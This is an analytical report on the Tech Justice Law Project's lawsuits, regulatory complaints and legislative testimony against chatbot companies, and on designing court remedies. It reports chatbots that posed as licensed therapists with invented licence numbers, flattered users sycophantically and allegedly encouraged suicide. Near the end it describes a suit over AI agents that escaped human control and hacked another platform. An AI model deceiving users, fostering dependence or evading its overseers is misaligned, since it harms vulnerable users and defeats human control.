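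On October 8, 2025, Jain, Garcia and TJLP's policy counsel, Melodi Dinçer, testified to a Georgia Senate study committee, according to Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025). Jain asked for a law defining AI as a product, a ban on collecting data from under-18s, limits on conversation length and a ban on chatbots offering unlicensed professional services. She also warned against federal proposals to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Dinçer spoke about digital replicas and described a Texas father who found a chatbot imitating his murdered daughter.

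The committee heard five months of testimony and unanimously adopted its final report in December, according to the Georgia Senate's *Senate Study Committee on the Impact of Social Media and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its members then filed two bills based on their recommendations, according to the Georgia Senate's *Georgia Senators File Bipartisan Bills to Protect Kids Online* (2026). Besides TJLP, the committee heard from parents, teachers, doctors and police officers, so this sequence of events supports only the claim that TJLP contributed.

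### Complaints to regulators

TJLP also complained to regulators, which it could do without an injured client or a new law. In June 2025 it joined 21 other groups in a complaint about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as therapists. The Consumer Federation of America led the effort and sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The groups alleged that the chatbots invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025) noted that the companies' own terms told users not to seek professional advice from the products.

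This argument does not depend on the hard question of whether a chatbot is a product, because states already control who may practise as a psychologist or a doctor. But it applies only to regulated titles, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the Senate that most states do not regulate the word "therapist".

In 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI over a chatbot that had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania licence number. The suit's legal theory is similar to that of the 2025 complaint. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* mentions that complaint but does not claim credit for the suit. Prinstein's association had separately complained to the FTC. TJLP says its work has focused government attention on therapy chatbots, which is plausible,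 but it shares the credit with at least 22 other organisations.

Two youth groups, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, were among TJLP's most regular partners. In January 2025 they joined its complaint alleging that Replika's maker used fake testimonials and promised emotional benefits without clinical evidence, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). That April, youth organisations filed a brief in Garcia's case, according to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The Young People's Alliance later signed the therapy complaint, and Encode endorsed the AI LEAD Act.

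### How Character.AI came to bar minors from open-ended chat

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. TJLP and its clients had long asked the company to raise its age limit and stop marketing to children, so this is the best case for testing whether its work changes products. The main events came in this order:

- October 22, 2024: Garcia sued, partly over the lack of age checks. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.
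- The following months: Character.AI promised parental controls, stronger filters, notices about time spent and a separate model for minors, but no age verification, as Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* reported.
- May 21, 2025: Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward.
- September 2025: The FTC opened an inquiry into seven AI companies, including Character Technologies. Plaintiffs filed three more suits against the company and Google on September 15 and 16, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Garcia asked the Senate for an age limit of 18.
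- October 28, 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would have imposed such a limit on companion chatbots.
- October 29, 2025: Character.AI announced its own.

Character.AI attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators, Fortune (2025) reported. The company was still fighting the lawsuit and had reason not to credit it, so its explanation doesn't rule out the lawsuit as a cause. TJLP was fairly careful in its press release, saying that the change came after its original suit, investigations by state attorneys general and other recent cases. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) that technology companies make such announcements when they face government pressure and bad publicity.

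The timing suggests that Garcia's suit was not enough on its own to cause the decision. Character.AI responded to the suit within a day, but it made only smaller changes and let minors stay on the app for another year. It acted after regulators, senators and new plaintiffs had all put pressure on it within about six weeks. California's new law, SB 243, does not explain the decision either, because it allows minors to keep using companion chatbots. Fear of stricter federal law might explain it, although the company could hardly have planned the change in the one day after the GUARD Act appeared.

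Some of these rival causes were themselves connected to TJLP. Its clients supplied much of the Senate testimony, and Doe said that Garcia's example had given her the courage to sue. But senators in both parties had also been alarmed by a leaked Meta document that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and TJLP had no known part in exposing it. At most, the sequence of events suggests that Garcia's case started a process that others then joined, and that Character.AI would probably have acted later without it. Only the company's internal records could show how its executives weighed the lawsuit against other pressures.

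Jain called the age limit "a good first step" in the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025). She said Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy, or what would happen to children who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on. She objected mainly that the features that encourage emotional dependence remained in place, for adults as well. TJLP added that the product was designed primarily to collect and profit from users' data, an incentive that an age limit does not change.

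The privacy concern has some basis. According to Futurism's *Scratch That*, the company planned to estimate users' ages with an in-house tool that analyses their chats and connected accounts. Her main objection also points to a difficulty for TJLP, which is that a company can meet the simplest demand in a design case and keep the design that made its product profitable. Character.AI promised the age checks that TJLP and Garcia had publicly demanded but kept its chatbots' human mannerisms, although Conway had treated both as matters of design.

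### OpenAI's two announcements

OpenAI twice announced safety measures on days when it faced public criticism. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, the company published a post about better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. On the morning of the Senate hearing, Altman published another post, on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. He described a system for estimating users' ages and said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers. Raine asked the Senate for the same restriction later that day. Hawley said sarcastically that the post had come out "just coincidentally".

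Hawley was probably right about the date. OpenAI had good reason to announce something before three parents testified on television. But age estimation takes longer to plan than the three weeks between the Raines' suit and the hearing, so OpenAI had probably begun the work before the suit, for reasons that can't be inferred from the timing. The FTC's inquiry, which also covered OpenAI, had opened only days before the hearing. Litigation and testimony therefore explain the timing of OpenAI's promises better than their content. Raine called the first set of promises thin and said that the company had asked for 120 days. OpenAI did not announce a separate ChatGPT for Teens until August 2026.

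### The Garcia settlement

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, according to court filings reported by Fortune (2026). The parties did not publish the terms, including any payment to Garcia or any promises about the product or her access to her son's last messages. By settling, Garcia avoided a trial over the cause of his death and probably years of appeals over the First Amendment.

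At the Georgia hearing, Republican state senator Ed Setzler had urged Garcia not to settle, telling her: "Every single detail of this needs to be put in front of Americans." His request shows how a client's interests can differ from a campaign's. The choice was Garcia's, because American lawyers must follow a client's decision about whether to settle, even when the case matters to many other people.

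The outcome had considerable drawbacks for TJLP's strategy. No appeals court will now decide in this case whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech, although Conway's order also avoids the risk of reversal. There will be no public trial, at which the companies' employees would have testified and internal documents could have become evidence. No judge ordered a change to the product, so no public court order from Garcia's case prevents Character.AI from relaxing its age limit.

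A settlement also gives lawmakers less to work with than a verdict does. In March 2026 Sally Harrell, co-chair of the Georgia committee that had heard from Garcia, argued for legislation in an Atlanta newspaper. *Children are succumbing to tech addiction. Georgia has a bipartisan solution* (Harrell, 2026) began with two findings from that week, one by a California jury against Meta and YouTube and the other against Meta in New Mexico. Harrell wrote that legislators had been watching those cases for a sign of how juries would treat later ones.

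## Many plaintiffs and the design of court orders, 2026

By the time Garcia settled, TJLP had begun a larger group of cases. On November 6, 2025, it and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California state courts, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. In four of the suits, families alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a relative's suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, said that ChatGPT had caused their delusions.

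Only one of the seven users, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, was a minor. The other six were adults between 23 and 48. An age limit like Character.AI's would not have protected them, so their lawyers had to argue that the design itself was at fault.

### The case against GPT-4o

The lawyers described what the suits had in common in a petition that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). All of them concerned GPT-4o, the model Raine had asked OpenAI to withdraw, and harm in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released it without reasonable safety testing or warnings, and that five features made users psychologically dependent on it:

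- a memory that stored intimate details from earlier conversations
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy
- sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and affirm whatever they feel
- replies that pushed users to keep the conversation going
- constant availability, which could displace human relationships

Some of these features are better grounds for a design claim than others. All-night availability is hard to call a defect, because any website has it. Sycophancy is probably the most dangerous feature, but it consists of what the chatbot writes, which Judge Conway had treated as content in Garcia's case. Memory may be the safest ground, because OpenAI can limit what ChatGPT retains without a judge having to assess any particular reply.

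Every suit claimed both strict product liability and negligence. The four families also relied on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of them also cited the manslaughter statute. Like the statutes in Garcia's complaint, these were written for human offenders.

### Coordination in San Francisco

In November 2025 the lawyers asked for a single judge to manage the seven suits and the Raines' case. They estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would take sworn interviews with at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. A group as small as TJLP could hardly conduct those interviews separately for each client.

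OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which was suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after consulting ChatGPT. Edelson PC represented both opponents. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination of what were by then 12 cases, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). He also paused the cases until a new judge took over, and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. OpenAI had already asked for a pause. A family whose case is further along has reason to resist waiting for the others.

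Coordination may still give TJLP a precedent, which the Garcia settlement did not. Murphy named a California appeals court to review the coordinated cases, and a published decision from that court would bind trial courts throughout the state.

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. Courts have usually viewed software that way, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to LLMs. If OpenAI wins this point, the plaintiffs keep their negligence claims, which are harder to prove. No trial date or ruling on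 the question had been publicly reported by then.

OpenAI has used a different defence in a Florida federal court, where a woman blames ChatGPT for encouraging the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make when users have told the chatbot they want to die. OpenAI failed to end a separate federal suit over Adams's death, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

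### Later suits by TJLP

TJLP sued again in June 2026 on behalf of a mother who had lost a child, and in July on behalf of Michael Lines, who had survived a suicide attempt. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new suits on October 14, on top of a dozen earlier ones. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the four, one with the Social Media Victims Law Center and two with the trial firm McKool Smith, and expected them to join the coordinated group.

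The most important of these cases for TJLP's argument concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT steered conversations about Stoic philosophy toward the idea that death is freedom. When Mathias asked in late March whether he should kill himself, the chatbot allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Altman had promised six months earlier that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers. If the allegation is true, the promise failed in at least this case, perhaps because OpenAI's system did not recognise Mathias as a teenager. Logs obtained in discovery could show whether it did.

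TJLP also took its approach beyond chatbots. On April 21, 2026, it and the firm Tycko & Zavareei filed a class action against Meta on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America and consumers in Washington, D.C., according to Tech Justice Law. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of deceiving consumers while profiting from scam advertising. The main client is an established organisation rather than a grieving family, and the case involves neither a suicide nor the question of whether software is a product.

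### Why money may not be enough

A plaintiff who wins still has to tell the judge what the company should do differently. TJLP worked on that problem for about two years with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and the Neely Center. Georgetown University and the Knight Foundation launched the institute in 2024, and the Neely Center's design code for social media has influenced state legislation. Staff of all three organizations wrote the resulting report, and four of its eight authors, including Jain, work for TJLP.

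Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements on privacy, tobacco, opioids, e-cigarettes, gambling and police misconduct. They interviewed lawyers and researchers who had worked on complex cases, and in late 2025 they discussed a draft over two days with more than 60 people, including staff of state attorneys general and plaintiffs' firms.

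They conclude that damages alone rarely change a profitable business, because a large company can keep the profitable design and pay the damages out of its continuing profits. They therefore recommend combining damages with three kinds of injunctive relief.

| Kind of remedy | What the company would have to do | Earlier example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Remove unsafe features or switch them off by default; collect less data; stop targeting advertising at minors | Epic Games turned off voice and text chat by default for children | Research on which chatbot features cause harm is at an early stage |
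| Mitigation | Provide controls for users and parents, easy account deletion, and deadlines for answering reports | Zoom gave users more control over security settings | Few people use such tools |
| Governance | Appoint a compliance officer, pay for an independent monitor, change staff incentives, measure harm and release documents | Opioid makers ended pay tied to sales volume | Companies may treat the duties as box-ticking |

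Chapman and colleagues expect two popular remedies, staff training and requests for users' consent, to underperform. Privacy settlements routinely require training, but it has not been shown to change how companies design products. People who see too many consent requests stop reading them and click through. Reporting buttons are similarly doubtful if nobody at the company acts on the reports. Their report cites a Reuters finding that Meta historically acted on only 4 per cent of about 100,000 valid fraud reports a week.

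The review is better evidence that companies and courts will accept such terms than that the terms reduce harm. Its examples mostly show what an order required, and the results it discusses were mixed. For instance, independent monitors of police departments have had uneven effects, and companies' compliance reports tend to become formulaic.

### From a defect to a measured result

The following hypothetical order against OpenAI, built from the report's recommendations, shows how the parts would fit together.

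1. **The defect.** The plaintiffs prove that GPT-4o's imitation of empathy, combined with its memory of private disclosures, made distressed users dependent on it.
2. **The order.** OpenAI must give minors a version without human-like mannerisms. For adults, it must switch off long-term memory of emotional disclosures by default and warn anyone who switches it back on. It may not pay bonuses for longer conversations.
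3. **The monitor.** A team of specialists, paid by OpenAI but answerable to the court, inspects test records, interviews employees and hires auditors with no stake in the result.
4. **The measurement.** OpenAI runs a holdout experiment, and an independent body surveys users.

In a holdout experiment, a company picks some users at random and keeps them on the existing version of a product, while everyone else receives each new feature. Chapman and colleagues want these experiments to last at least 12 months. Most product tests cover one change for a short time, so they can miss harm that builds up slowly or comes from several changes together.

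Suppose OpenAI has complied with the order and then keeps 100,000 randomly chosen users on the safer version for a year. At the end, 2 per cent say they turn to ChatGPT instead of friends or family when they are distressed, compared with 3 per cent of a similar number who received later updates. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large in groups of this size. The updates are probably the cause, and the monitor can ask the court to order OpenAI to find and reverse the ones responsible.

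The experiment would test what OpenAI did after the order but not the order itself. Testing the order would mean leaving some users on the version the court had just found dangerous, which no judge is likely to allow. The monitor would instead have to compare surveys from before and after the order, and other things may have changed in between. Suicides are also too rare to compare reliably between groups of this size, so the monitor would need to measure earlier signs of trouble, such as dependence or lost sleep.

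Litigation has made measurement orders more necessary. Plaintiffs use companies' internal research to prove that executives knew of a danger, and Chapman and colleagues report that companies have responded by cutting back such research. An order to keep measuring would prevent companies from avoiding this knowledge. But Chapman and colleagues think such orders suit attorneys general and regulators better than private plaintiffs, because somebody has to supervise them for years. TJLP's own suits against OpenAI are private, so it may need a state to obtain the remedy that would best show whether its strategy works.

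### Whether lawsuits have produced design duties

The first large verdicts against social media companies came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. A California jury found Meta and Google substantially responsible for harm from one plaintiff's social media addiction and awarded $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled similar claims before trial.

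Both juries awarded money, but neither award required a company to change a feature. Any requirement to change a design has to come from a judge's later order or a settlement, so a verdict helps TJLP mainly by giving a company a reason to negotiate. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, in what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark agreement. That sequence fits TJLP's theory of change, although the states' own claims may have been enough to make Meta settle. The agreement should be judged by whether it changes particular features and lets someone outside Meta check them.

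Older settlements pass that test more clearly. Under a fair housing agreement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how its system delivers advertisements and accepted outside checks on the results. It must also notify the department before adding targeting options. The drugstore chain Rite Aid had to delete facial images and any algorithms developed from them. Private class actions have also led to design changes at Zoom and Thomson Reuters. There is less precedent for winning design changes through an individual death or injury suit, the kind TJLP has mostly brought against OpenAI.

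OpenAI made its latest change voluntarily, announcing ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Jain responded with a statement on September 14. The Habib family's suit, filed a month later, challenges the idea behind such a product. TJLP and its co-counsel allege that developing minds are not equipped to handle ChatGPT, and Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, asked, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" A separate version for teenagers resembles the safer default that TJLP and its partners recommend, if it leaves out the human-like features. But OpenAI can still change it, and it does not help adults, including most of the November 2025 plaintiffs.

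### Lessons from tobacco and opioids

Chapman and colleagues support the claim that lawsuits can shape regulation by citing a 2021 comparison of tobacco and opioid litigation by the legal scholars Nora Freeman Engstrom and Robert Rabin. The two industries offer different lessons for chatbots.

The 1998 tobacco settlement with the states restricted advertising, raised the price of cigarettes and provided more than $50 million for oversight. Higher prices discourage smoking, so the money itself helped prevent harm. Damages against OpenAI would not discourage free users of ChatGPT in this way, which strengthens the case for court orders that require design changes.

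Opioids are a closer comparison in one respect, because they have legitimate medical uses. The settlements therefore left the drugs on sale but changed how companies sold them. Manufacturers had to stop rewarding staff for selling more, and a chatbot maker might similarly have to stop rewarding staff for longer conversations. But a chatbot company can change its product overnight, so a fixed list of banned features would soon be out of date.

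Both industries also had to release internal documents. Researchers have produced hundreds of publications using a public archive that includes the tobacco companies' documents, and Chapman and colleagues want similar archives for technology cases. A private settlement like Garcia's doesn't give researchers a comparable archive.

### The other plaintiffs

TJLP was the first to sue over some of these harms, but it is now one of many plaintiffs' lawyers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company too. These eight share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages.

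The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, so their cases depend less than TJLP's on ChatGPT counting as a product. They also object to sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion, as TJLP had a year earlier. But Bernard and Hendrix trace that part of the complaints to the states' campaign against Meta. TJLP has met regularly with the staff of attorneys general since 2024 and may have influenced some of them, but the similarity between the complaints does not prove that it did.

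In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). In one incident, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped and then hacked another company's platform. The groups seek a court order rather than damages, and they do not need a bereaved client. They share TJLP's premise that an existing general law can restrain AI companies, but they apply it to the danger of losing control of AI rather than to a user's dependence on a chatbot.

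### The objection to policy by court order

Critics of these lawsuits object that they let judges and advocates make policy that no legislature has passed. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. An order against sycophancy would restrict what ChatGPT may write to all of them, although almost none would be parties to the case. In California, a settlement could impose restrictions like those in AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

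Supporters can reply that legislatures created much of this power by passing consumer protection laws that allow courts to stop unlawful conduct. Settlements have long required changes to dangerous products, including cars made by General Motors and Honda. A court order binds only the defendant, who can appeal on First Amendment grounds, and a legislature can change the underlying law.

The reply is convincing for an order that a judge issues after a trial and limits to the harm proved there. It is weaker for settlements, because a company may accept limits on its chatbot's output to end a case, and nobody in the negotiation represents the users who want to read that output. It is also weaker for remedies that go beyond the harm in the case. Chapman and colleagues recommend requiring companies to let users take their data to a competitor, but acknowledge that this is not yet an established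 remedy in the United States and that legislators are still debating it. They could not agree on orders to remove end-to-end encryption from private messages, which have been demanded in social media litigation. Such an order would reduce every user's privacy to protect some users, and a legislature should make that choice.
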